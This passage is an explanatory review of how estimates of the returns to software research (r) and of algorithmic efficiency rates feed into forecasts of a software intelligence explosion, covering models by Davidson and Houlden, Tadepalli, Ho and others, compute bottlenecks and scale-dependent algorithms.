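Generating synthetic text with a very large model can take far more compute than training a smaller model on it. If a model with 400 billion parameters generates text for one with 8 billion, each token takes about 17 times as much compute to generate as the smaller model needs to train on it once. Developers can reduce the generation compute per trained model by reusing the text for many models or by generating it with a smaller model.

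How much of the larger model's compute to count depends on the purpose of the estimate. If the larger model already exists and the developer wants a smaller copy, only the extra compute needed to make the copy matters. An estimate of the compute needed to build the smaller model from nothing should include all of the larger model's compute too. Suppose the larger model took 100 units of compute and the smaller one 25. Counting only the smaller model's compute gives a fourfold gain, but building both takes 125 units, 25% more than building the larger model alone.

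### Whether AI researchers could speed up gains from data

A takeoff model needs an estimate of how much faster efficiency would improve if AI systems did far more research. That research could speed up gains from data as well as gains from algorithms. An AI system can write a new filter, train a small model on the filtered text, check its score, and try again without waiting for a person. Much of the measured improvement in public datasets came from this kind of repeated testing.

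Automated curation would still face two limits. Ardalani and colleagues found that small experiments can lead researchers to pick the wrong dataset for a large run, so AI researchers would need some large tests, which would use chips needed for other work. The gains could also run out. Most of the datasets in the 2019 to 2025 experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and once the best text has been selected, further filtering cannot improve the data much.

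Adding AI researchers would do less to speed up the collection of new human text and expertise. People write new text at their own pace, and experts have limited hours to write questions, solve problems and correct models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts. If this spending produces part of the measured gain, forecasters who credit the whole gain to research will overestimate r, the returns to software research. For example, if they estimate r = 1 but a third of the efficiency gain, in log points, came from buying expert data, research alone would give r = 0.67.

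AI systems may replace some of the experts. In programming and mathematics, they can create exercises whose answers software can check. A model can also spend a long time on a problem and then train a successor to reach the same answer faster, so even the most capable model can produce useful training data without a stronger teacher. If the stock of hardware is fixed, generating this data leaves less compute for training, experiments and running the AI systems that do the research. In fields where software can't check the answers, such as planning a research programme, human experts' time may remain a bottleneck for longer.

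## How an error in the rate changes a takeoff forecast

If the measured rate of efficiency progress is too high, a takeoff model's initial rate of progress will be too high, and so will its value of r, the returns to software research. This matters most when r is near 1, where a small error can change the forecast from fading progress to explosive progress.

### Where the formula for r comes from

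Takeoff models usually borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to fit it to data on particular technologies, including software. Applied to algorithmic efficiency, A, it reads:

dA/dt = θ × I^λ × A^(1−β)

Here, I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well people can do research in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is positive, the exponent on A is below one, so the same research effort produces a smaller percentage gain as efficiency rises.

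Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose research input has been growing at a steady rate, g_I, and efficiency has been growing steadily too. The left side is then constant, so the rise in I^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). This requires λ × g_I = β × g_A, which rearranges to:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

The ratio gives r without separate values for λ and β.

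Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so research input is proportional to A, and the growth equation becomes:

g_A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate if λ is greater than β (r above 1) and lowers it if λ is smaller (r below 1). But r alone doesn't determine how much the growth rate changes. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 7%. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is also 1.2, but each doubling raises the growth rate by only 3.5%.

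### From a yearly rate to a forecast

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, uses staff counts at leading AI companies since late 2022 to estimate that research input grows by 0.86 log points a year. With that figure as the denominator of r, efficiency has to improve 2.36-fold a year for r to reach 1.

The table divides each of four rates by the same denominator. Its last two columns also use two median assumptions from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). The first is that full automation initially makes software progress eight times as fast, and the second is that doubling the number of researchers then raises the pace by 23%. Ten doublings are about a thousandfold gain.

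| Efficiency gain per year | r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 0.52 | 21% longer | 62 months |
| 2.1 times | 0.86 | 3% longer | 16 months |
| 3 times | 1.28 | 4% shorter | 8 months |
| 10 times | 2.68 | 12% shorter | 3 months |

These rows show how sensitive the forecast is to the rate. They are not four competing forecasts, because the rates measure different things. The 1.57-fold rate comes from retraining small models with newer recipes and data, and the 2.1-fold rate comes from Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress up to 2023. The threefold rate measures text loss in pretraining, while the tenfold rate includes post-training.

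A thousandfold gain takes 23 times as long in the top row as in the bottom row. On a log scale, about half of that difference comes from the starting speed and the rest from r.

Raising the rate from 2.1-fold to threefold crosses the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress, but this makes little difference at first because each doubling time differs from the last by only a few percent. Over time, though, the doubling times at the threefold rate shrink so steadily that the equation gives infinite efficiency after 21 months, which never happens at the 2.1-fold rate. No real technology improves without limit, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling to their model.

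An error in the rate also matters more when r is close to 1. If the true rate is 2.3-fold instead of threefold, r drops below 1 and the forecast no longer includes an explosion. If it is sevenfold instead of tenfold, r is still about 2.3. Ho's 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year corresponds to r between 0.8 and 4.5, so it includes both fading progress and very rapid acceleration.

### What each forecast uses as its rate

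Eth and Davidson divide the pace of efficiency gains in several areas of software by the growth in research input. Tadepalli lists their result as an r between 1 and 4. If efficiency had actually grown half as fast in log points, r would be between 0.5 and 2, and the threshold of 1 would be at the midpoint of that range on a log scale.

Davidson and Houlden extend that work by simulating how far and how fast an explosion would go. Their simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. To estimate r, they start with Erdil and colleagues' finding that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input, then make five corrections.

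| Reason for the correction | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to work with | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

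The factor of 9/16 replaces Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month halving time for image recognition with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the final estimate in effect depends on the slower rate of about 1.7-fold a year. If the true halving time were 19 months, a rate of 1.5-fold a year, the median r would be 1 instead of 1.2.

Several of the corrections are guesses, and they change r more than many of the disputed differences in the rate would. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, and they call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

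They also need a starting speed. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, which they shorten to six months to include post-training. They then halve that to three months because they measure software by how much research labour it supplies, and more capable AI researchers count as extra labour. Doubling every three months is a sixteenfold gain each year.

In 57% of their simulations, software improvements alone produce at least three years' worth of AI progress in one year, and in 18% they produce at least ten years' worth. A year's worth of progress here means a year of gains from both compute and software at recent rates.

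Reporting results in years of recent software progress makes them less sensitive to the starting speed. If software efficiency had been doubling every six months instead of every three, the simulation would begin half as fast, but a year of recent progress would also contain half as many doublings, so the two effects would largely cancel. A forecast expressed as a thousandfold gain in efficiency is more sensitive because only the first effect applies.

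An error in r carries through to the forecast of how long acceleration lasts. Davidson and Houlden let r fall by a fixed amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit of possible software. If r is the starting value, acceleration ends after a fraction 1 − 1/r of the doublings to that limit. Their median distance to the limit is 44 doublings, so acceleration lasts for about 7 doublings if r starts at 1.2 and about 18 if it starts at 1.7.

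A variant of the simulation shows part of the effect of a higher r. It raises the median r to 1.7, moves the limit three years further away, and introduces automation gradually. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, but the chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%. The three-year result depends mainly on the initial speed-up from automation, which is often large enough on its own. Because the variant changes several assumptions at once, the increase to 32% is not the effect of r alone.

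The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relies less on r. According to Davidson and Houlden, it mostly estimates how long human researchers would need to reach each stage without AI help, then how much AI would speed them up. Its median forecast is eight months from an AI that matches the best human programmers to a superintelligent AI researcher. An error in the measured efficiency rate affects this kind of forecast only if it changes the forecasters' judgement of how much work remains, so the size of its effect isn't fixed.

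The efficiency rate matters when comparing the two forecasts. Davidson and Houlden guess that the *AI 2027* transition requires a millionfold increase in effective compute. At a recent growth rate of tenfold a year, that is six years of progress, and their model gives about a 20% chance of something faster. If physical compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, effective compute would grow fiftyfold a year, and the same transition would be three and a half years of progress.

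The economic model *GATE* uses the measured rate to set the productivity of research spending. An overestimate would make research too productive from the first simulated year, and each later gain would add too much to effective compute. But *GATE* also limits how easily AI can replace human work on other tasks, so faster software cannot fully make up for tasks that remain slow.

### From training efficiency to AI researchers

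The formula for r after automation assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the supply of AI research labour. But most measured rates are for training efficiency, and a model that takes half as much compute to train does not necessarily take half as much to run.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model two to four times as efficient to run. At the low end, each doubling of training efficiency gives only half a doubling in the number of AI researchers. The gain in research labour is much larger if improvements in the researchers' abilities are also counted. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency is then equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of research labour, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5.

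If training efficiency triples each year and research input grows by 0.86 log points, r is 0.64 under the lowest of these conversions and 3.2 under the highest. Going from the lowest to the highest therefore changes r as much as raising the yearly rate from 1.7-fold to 16-fold would. Better measurements of pretraining efficiency would not show which conversion is right. As a check, Davidson and Houlden estimated r from running efficiency alone and got 1 to 2, but that estimate again starts from computer vision and adds a guess for post-training.

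### Published values of r

Estimates of r exist for several kinds of software. The chess estimate in the table comes from Erdil and colleagues, and the other two come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
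| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Davidson and Houlden cite other results from Erdil and colleagues, including 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for software that solves logic puzzles called Boolean satisfiability problems. Even if every figure were exact, a forecaster would still have to decide which field automated AI research will resemble.

Chess has the cleanest measure of output. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, received frequent updates between 2013 and 2024, and anyone can test how much less computation a new version needs to play as well as an old one. Yet progress was uneven even there, and it jumped in 2020 when Stockfish's developers introduced neural networks. The steady-growth formula averages over such jumps.

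Language models have the highest central estimate, and even the lower limit is above 1, but this is weaker evidence for an explosion than it looks. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate of efficiency, so they had to assume that progress was constant. They also measured research input by counting published papers in natural language processing and deep learning.

Measuring inputs by OpenAI's staff and computing budgets instead gives a much lower r of 0.96, based on estimated growth of about 1.1 log points a year in efficiency and about 1.15 in inputs. Estimates of r for the same field can therefore be well above the threshold or slightly below it, even when they assume the same or nearly the same rate of algorithmic improvement.

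### What counts as research input

Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures of input often grow much faster than broad ones, because they start from a smaller base. In chess, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone working on game-playing software. In AI, one could count staff at a few companies or everyone whose research those companies use.

Tadepalli's alternative denominators give very different values of r. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year, so efficiency would need to grow by only 23% a year for r to reach 1, and threefold annual progress gives an r of 5.3. Staff at the leading companies grow by 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold, so the same progress gives an r of 1.28.

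Even the company figure is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill use 0.85 for OpenAI, a 2.3-fold yearly increase, but they also write that AI companies are almost doubling their headcounts. If staff doubled each year, the threshold would be 2 instead of 2.36.

Counting only researchers at companies leaves out ideas from elsewhere. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which carry information past a layer of the network and drew heavily on work in computer vision. The number of academic researchers probably grows more slowly than the number at companies, so including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also point out that academic ideas may not work at the scale of the largest models, which is a reason not to count the two groups equally.

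Economists have the same difficulty with older technologies. In a 2020 study of research productivity, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but could not measure all the research behind it, which included work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

Erdil and colleagues find that the data often can't show which measure of research input best explains changes in efficiency. The fit is frequently no better than with λ set to zero, which would mean that research input had no effect. Since that is absurd, the result shows how little information a short, noisy series contains.

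The numerator and denominator also tend to cover different years. The threefold estimate covers 2012 to 2023, while the company staff counts begin in late 2022. If research input grew by only 0.5 log points a year during the earlier period, the threefold rate would give an r of 2.2, not 1.28. If efficiency has improved faster since 2023, the mismatch also makes r too low.

Matching the dates would not completely remove the problem, because the formula requires steady growth. When companies suddenly start hiring faster, efficiency growth takes time to respond. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, about half of the adjustment happens within a year. A ratio measured soon after hiring speeds up is therefore too low.

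### When research also needs compute

Researchers need chips for experiments as well as people to design them. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute grew by 1.3 log points a year and that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Adding it to staff growth gives:

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 log points a year

This raises the threshold from 2.36-fold to about 3.2-fold a year, slightly above the familiar threefold estimate.

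Once hardware stops growing, r needs a second correction, because automation can then increase only the labour part of research input. The spending shares suggest that a 1% increase in labour raises input by one-third of a percent, in which case r must be divided by three. Ho and Whitfill note that this puts all their estimates below 1. The language-model value falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the OpenAI-based value from 0.96 to 0.32.

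Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter to allow for fixed experimental compute. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that growing budgets have not allowed companies to run many more experiments of that size. If so, growing compute contributed less to past progress than the spending shares imply. If they had used the two-thirds reduction, their final r would be about 0.5. The choice between these reductions affects the forecast as much as the choice between a 1.6-fold and a threefold efficiency rate.

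Both corrections depend on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily extra researchers can replace missing compute. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without more compute. At one, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, extra researchers always help but with diminishing returns. Above one, researchers can replace compute fairly easily.

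Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they treated all research compute as the input, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they looked at experiments near the scale of the largest models. The true elasticity cannot be negative, so the second result amounts to zero.

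If the first result is right, r still determines the forecast. The second result would rule out a lasting explosion on fixed hardware, however large the measured efficiency rate was. An intermediate elasticity could allow a large but limited speed-up. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity equivalent to about 0.83, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

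A reasonable reply is that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, so efficiency gains can increase both research inputs. This helps more with experiments that train a model to a fixed level of ability than with tests of an idea at the largest scale, because those tests will still occupy a large share of the chips.

Adding researchers can also stop helping once the work can't be divided any further, because some experiments have to finish before others can start. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones's equation has no such limit, so it predicts almost instant progress after a sudden, large increase in AI researchers. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining the work of millions of virtual researchers could delay an explosion, and that existing models leave this out.

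### A simulation of the combined uncertainty

Tadepalli's October 2026 model combines uncertainty about the efficiency rate with uncertainty about five other quantities. In the model, an explosion happens only if AI research output per unit of compute grows faster than research input (the efficiency condition, r > 1) and the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks quickly enough (the capability condition).

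Gains in AI's efficiency cannot replace gains in the range of tasks it can do, or vice versa. Human researchers become the bottleneck if AI becomes extremely efficient at some tasks but cannot do the rest. If AI can do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, companies have to spread the same compute over more work, and the supply of research labour does not grow.

Tadepalli estimates the capability condition from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Software accounts for an estimated 46% of that growth. Tadepalli uses the time skilled people take on METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. These figures give a capability measure of 3.45, above the threshold of 1.

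For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four earlier estimates. The last column shows the r that each would give by itself.

| Estimate | Log points a year | Weight | r by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open-weight models | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Pretraining compute needed for a given text loss | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed for a given image-recognition score | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

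The price estimate gets half the weight because the model needs the efficiency of running AI systems, not of training them. The other estimates measure the wrong kind of efficiency but cover a much longer period. The weighted average is 0.92 log points a year, or a 2.5-fold annual gain, and dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07. Reducing r by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. Efficiency met its condition in 56% of draws and capability in 85%. Both met their conditions in 49%, which produced an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws.

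The efficiency rate had by far the largest effect. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning all five other inputs would remove 24%, and the remaining 31% depends on how the rate combines with those inputs. Growth in research input was the next most important, at 11%.

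A different central rate would change these results. With the same spread around it, efficiency would meet its condition in roughly 31% of draws if the central rate were twofold, 71% if it were threefold and 99% if it were tenfold. At tenfold, capability would become the main obstacle to an explosion, which would occur in nearly 85% of draws.

The simulation probably understates how uncertain the rate is. Tadepalli averages the error margins of the four estimates but does not add the disagreement between them. The resulting 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year excludes one of the four estimates (0.09) and Ho's tenfold estimate. A wider range would probably make the rate account for even more of the forecast's uncertainty.

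Tadepalli draws the efficiency rate and software's share of time-horizon growth independently because they come from different data. But both reflect progress in algorithms, so an error in one could easily accompany an error in the other. If slow algorithmic progress lowered both, the two conditions would fail together more often than they do in the simulation.

The 49% figure is the share of draws from ranges chosen to represent the published evidence, which is noisy and covers mismatched periods. Tadepalli warns against reading the figure as the probability of an explosion.

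The model also leaves out compute for training and experiments, so the bottlenecks that Whitfill and Wu studied cannot stop an explosion in it. Other omissions could make an explosion look less likely than it is. The model assumes that humans always keep some share of the research tasks, so it cannot describe full automation. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would represent this only as greater efficiency at an existing task, although other forecasters expect such judgement to drive much of the acceleration.

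## Whether scale-dependent gains weaken the case for an intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion would happen on a fixed stock of chips, but past efficiency gains came while training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If some methods became more valuable because developers ran them at larger scale, progress on fixed hardware would have been slower. In that case, the measured rate is too high to use for forecasting an explosion, and any r calculated from it is too high as well.

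### What fixed hardware would take away

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the objection with invented numbers. In its example, mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that adopts it at the smaller scale and measures its benefit after scaling up will record a fourfold gain, although on fixed hardware the gain would have stayed at 1.1-fold. Gains enter r in log points, so the fourfold gain counts for almost 15 times as much as the 1.1-fold gain.

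Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case. The conventional model multiplies algorithmic efficiency, A, by training compute, T, to get capability. They replace it with:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If algorithm quality A already exceeds compute T, capability is T², and an analyst who measures efficiency as capability divided by compute gets T. If compute then grows fivefold in a year, the analyst reports fivefold algorithmic progress even if no algorithm has improved. Once compute stops growing, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become.

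### Ho's two corrections

In the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that earlier estimates of r need two corrections, one that raises r and one that lowers it. Many of those estimates assume threefold yearly progress, but Ho's best guess is tenfold. Ho expects this change to raise r several-fold, but the formula gives a smaller increase, because ln 10 is only 2.1 times ln 3. Ho is also unsure that progress was this fast before the recent growth of post-training.

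The other correction lowers r. Ho knows of no intelligence explosion model that includes growing training compute as a source of software progress. In these models, software progress comes from research effort alone, or from research effort and compute for experiments, so they probably overstate how much research contributed.

The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper suggests how large this second correction could be. In log points, its 155-fold gain at fixed compute is about half the gain along the path that frontier compute actually took. Multiplying r by 2.1 and then halving it would leave it almost unchanged.

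After reviewing the evidence, Ho considers an intelligence explosion less likely than before, though the bottlenecks do not seem strong enough to rule one out. Ho gives roughly a 15% chance to a very fast explosion, in which software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year. The same improvement would take five years at Ho's estimate of the recent rate.

The compute bottleneck may be weaker for progress from better data. Ho suggests that AI systems might drive an intelligence explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments. But some gains from data shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps at small compute budgets but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

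### Inventions that only larger runs make useful

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms conclude that the evidence could support an argument for or against an intelligence explosion, depending on how inventions become available. If researchers draw them from a pool that stays the same as training runs grow, the historical rate of progress shows how quickly people find inventions, and it should be a reasonable guide to progress on fixed hardware.

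The notes contrast this with a world in which each increase in compute makes a new set of inventions useful. In that world, past progress depended on growing compute, which is a reason to expect slower progress if compute stops growing. But past progress is also a poorer guide to future progress, because a new set of inventions may be much richer than earlier ones. An intelligence explosion that began after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might produce many methods that would be useless at 10²⁷ FLOP.

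An appendix to the Rosetta Stone paper supports part of this. Ho and colleagues point out that if better methods make capability rise more steeply with compute, they can improve capability more at larger compute budgets. In their equation, k is the capability gained from each log point of compute. Raising k by 10%, from 0.168 to 0.185, would add about 0.19 more capability units at 10²⁶ FLOP than at 10²¹. That difference equals almost eight months of progress at the rate they measured for the best models.

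The optimistic argument is mostly an argument for greater uncertainty about r, which does not always make an explosion more likely. Widening the range around the best estimate raises the chance that r is above 1 if that estimate is below 1, but lowers that chance if the estimate is already above 1.

Fixed hardware would also prevent the increases in scale that make new inventions useful. AI researchers would be limited to inventions useful at the existing scale, and these might run out faster than inventions did in the past. But few people have ever had access to the largest training runs, so many of these inventions could still be undiscovered when AI systems take over the research.

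Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too. A model has to solve a problem occasionally before training can reinforce the solution, and small models tend to stop improving at a lower level of performance. If this is right, the fixed-hardware objection also applies to the higher estimates that include post-training. But nobody has measured how the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

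### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher who co-wrote several of the forecasts based on r, answered the objection on 26 November 2026. He accepts that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely but expects the effect to be small. Its size depends on how much a company scales up between discovering a method and measuring its benefit.

Davidson's example, whose numbers are again invented, concerns a company that trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. To measure a year's progress, the company looks at the 2026 model's performance and uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match it. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is:

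10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

Davidson rounds this to 3, a figure that includes any extra benefit the new methods got from the larger training run. To remove that benefit, the company would train a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is a factor of 2.5.

The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. If the company had waited three years at the same pace, compute would have grown 27-fold, and the advantage of scale-dependent methods could have grown much more.

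Even the one-year correction could still matter when r is close to 1. It lowers r by 17% if the uncorrected gain is threefold, and by 24% if it is 3.3-fold. With research input growing by 0.86 log points a year, threefold progress gives an r of 1.28 and 2.5-fold progress gives 1.07. A correction of this size would push any estimate of r between 1 and 1.2 below the threshold of 1.

The scaled-down test also requires less extrapolation, an advantage that does not depend on these numbers. The usual comparison extends the 2025 scaling curve to ten times the compute of the largest 2025 run. The scaled-down model requires extending it to only 2.5 times that run's compute, which leaves less room for error.

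The weakest part of the reply is its assumption about how companies calculate efficiency gains. Davidson guesses that the rumoured tenfold yearly gains come from comparing successive models in this way. If companies instead compared new models with a much older baseline, the bias would be larger.

Davidson asks companies to publish the figures needed for the corrected calculation, and some have begun to release related data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses OpenAI's results for 13 models on text from its own codebase. Loss on that text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But a plot of loss against release date cannot by itself show how much of the decline came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

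### Rates measured over a decade

A short gap between discovery and measurement does not remove the bias from rates that researchers fitted to a decade of models. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction can be used to estimate the bias over that longer period. On their fitted curves, the Transformer was about 90 times as efficient as an LSTM at the compute used to train the first Transformers in 2017. By 2023, larger training runs had raised that gain to 352 times, even with the mistaken Kaplan rule for splitting compute.

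If the Transformer is counted at its 2017 value, and the factors of 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 for other improvements are kept, the total gain is about 870-fold instead of 3,360-fold. The table compares both totals with the 155-fold gain at fixed compute. All three are spread over 2012 to 2023 and divided by the same 0.86 log points of research growth.

| How the gain is counted | Total gain | Gain per year | r |
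|---|---|---|---|
| All inventions at 2023 compute | 3,360 times | 2.1 times | 0.86 |
| The Transformer at 2017 compute | about 870 times | 1.9 times | 0.72 |
| All inventions at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155 times | 1.6 times | 0.53 |

The differences between the rows are more informative than the values of r, because the figure for research growth comes from later years. Counting the Transformer at its 2017 value lowers r by 17%, which is surprisingly little for such a long period. The Transformer was already a very large improvement in 2017, so most of its value in log points did not depend on later scaling.

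Holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout lowers r by 38%. This also excludes gains from inventions that became useful only because training runs grew, such as the Chinchilla correction. An explosion on fixed hardware would lack those gains too, so this larger reduction is probably the better guide to what a decade-long rate leaves out. Both reductions depend on extrapolating the LSTM's scaling curve a long way.

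### Which rates the takeoff models use

Published takeoff models do not use the private year-on-year comparisons that Davidson's reply is about.

| Model | Rate of efficiency progress | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 3 times a year | Text loss, 2012 to 2023 |
| Chan and colleagues | 6.3 times a year, as a starting speed | Recent estimates of training efficiency |
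| Davidson and Houlden | 1.7 times a year, to correct r | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.5 times a year | Recent prices and three longer-run estimates |

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is the most vulnerable to this objection because they use a decade-long rate and get an r of exactly 1, so any downward correction would put r below the threshold. They acknowledge that their calculation does not account for scale dependence.

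In Chan and colleagues' simulation, the rate of algorithmic efficiency gains determines how long the first doubling takes. If part of that rate came from growing compute, the simulated explosion would start too fast, but this alone would not change whether progress accelerates or fades.

Davidson and Houlden had already corrected for fixed hardware. The image-recognition rate they used has a fixed target, AlexNet's accuracy, so newer methods did not benefit from larger training runs. Their correction cut r by 44%, from 3 to 1.7, more than either reduction in Davidson's later example. They then subtracted 0.5 because easy improvements may run out before full automation, which left 1.2. With a cut of 17 to 24% and the same subtraction, their final r would have been about 1.8 to 2.0. Davidson's reply therefore gives no reason to lower their estimate further, and might justify raising it.

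Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accounts for the objection differently. One of its four estimates, with a sixth of the weight, counts only language-model gains that do not depend on scale. Dropping that estimate would raise the average from 0.92 to 1.08 log points a year, and r from 1.07 to 1.26. But excluding scale-dependent inventions altogether is too strict, even with hardware fixed. A new method as good as the Transformer would still bring a large gain at the existing scale, even if that gain never grew.

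### Finding better methods without larger training runs

Ho describes two ways around the bottleneck. Researchers could find a method so good at the existing scale that it needs no extra compute, or they could find many smaller improvements that work at every scale. Ho suspects that both are difficult, because otherwise researchers would already have done them.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest why they might not have. While compute was growing quickly, developers had most to gain from methods that worked well in larger runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. AI systems assigned to improve themselves on fixed hardware could redirect their research in the same way.

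The NanoGPT speedrun roughly shows how fast progress can be under such a constraint, because its model size is nearly fixed. Gundlach estimates that the operations needed for training have fallen about 1.6-fold a year since the original GPT-2. Training time has fallen faster, by about 2.5-fold a year on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, partly because engineers got more operations per second out of each chip. Both rates are below threefold, but what a small group of volunteers found is a poor guide to what millions of AI researchers could find.

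Testing new methods could be harder than thinking of them. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important scale-dependent invention may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so limits on compute would slow the discovery of such inventions as well as their use. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing the opposite problem, that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

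Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises this problem for AI researchers with small experiment budgets. Its summary describes the Transformer and mixture of experts as breakthroughs that bring gains only at large scale. That is too strong for the Transformer, which was already about six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024 and 90% on experiments. By a rough calculation, a company with fixed hardware and the same split could run nine experiments a year that each used as much compute as all its final runs together, or 9,000 at a thousandth of that size.

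The smaller experiments could easily mislead. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, cutting compute a thousandfold makes the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 15 times smaller. The Transformer would still look clearly better. But a new method with the same dependence on compute and only a fourfold advantage at full scale would look almost four times worse than the old one at the smaller scale.

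AI researchers could partly avoid this mistake by training each method at several small sizes and checking whether its advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper curve this way, using runs of no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. The approach is less reliable for changes like the Chinchilla correction, which made almost no difference in small runs. Better extrapolation would therefore reduce the number of large tests needed but probably not eliminate them.

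A company with fixed hardware could also do somewhat larger training runs. If final runs use a tenth of its research compute, it could make them up to ten times larger by giving up its experiments. Existing scale-dependent methods would then become more valuable, but the company could make this switch only once, and its AI researchers would have no compute left to test new ideas.

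## What company data and controlled experiments can settle

Outside analysts have to estimate training compute and guess at training methods, both of which AI companies know exactly. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published data on how much their researchers use AI, and Anthropic let an outside evaluator examine its internal data. These disclosures cover different quantities: the share of research tasks that AI does, the output of each researcher, and the overall speed at which models improve. Companies publish very little about a fourth quantity that takeoff models need, which is how much the compute required for a fixed level of performance has fallen in the past.

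### Automated tasks and faster researchers

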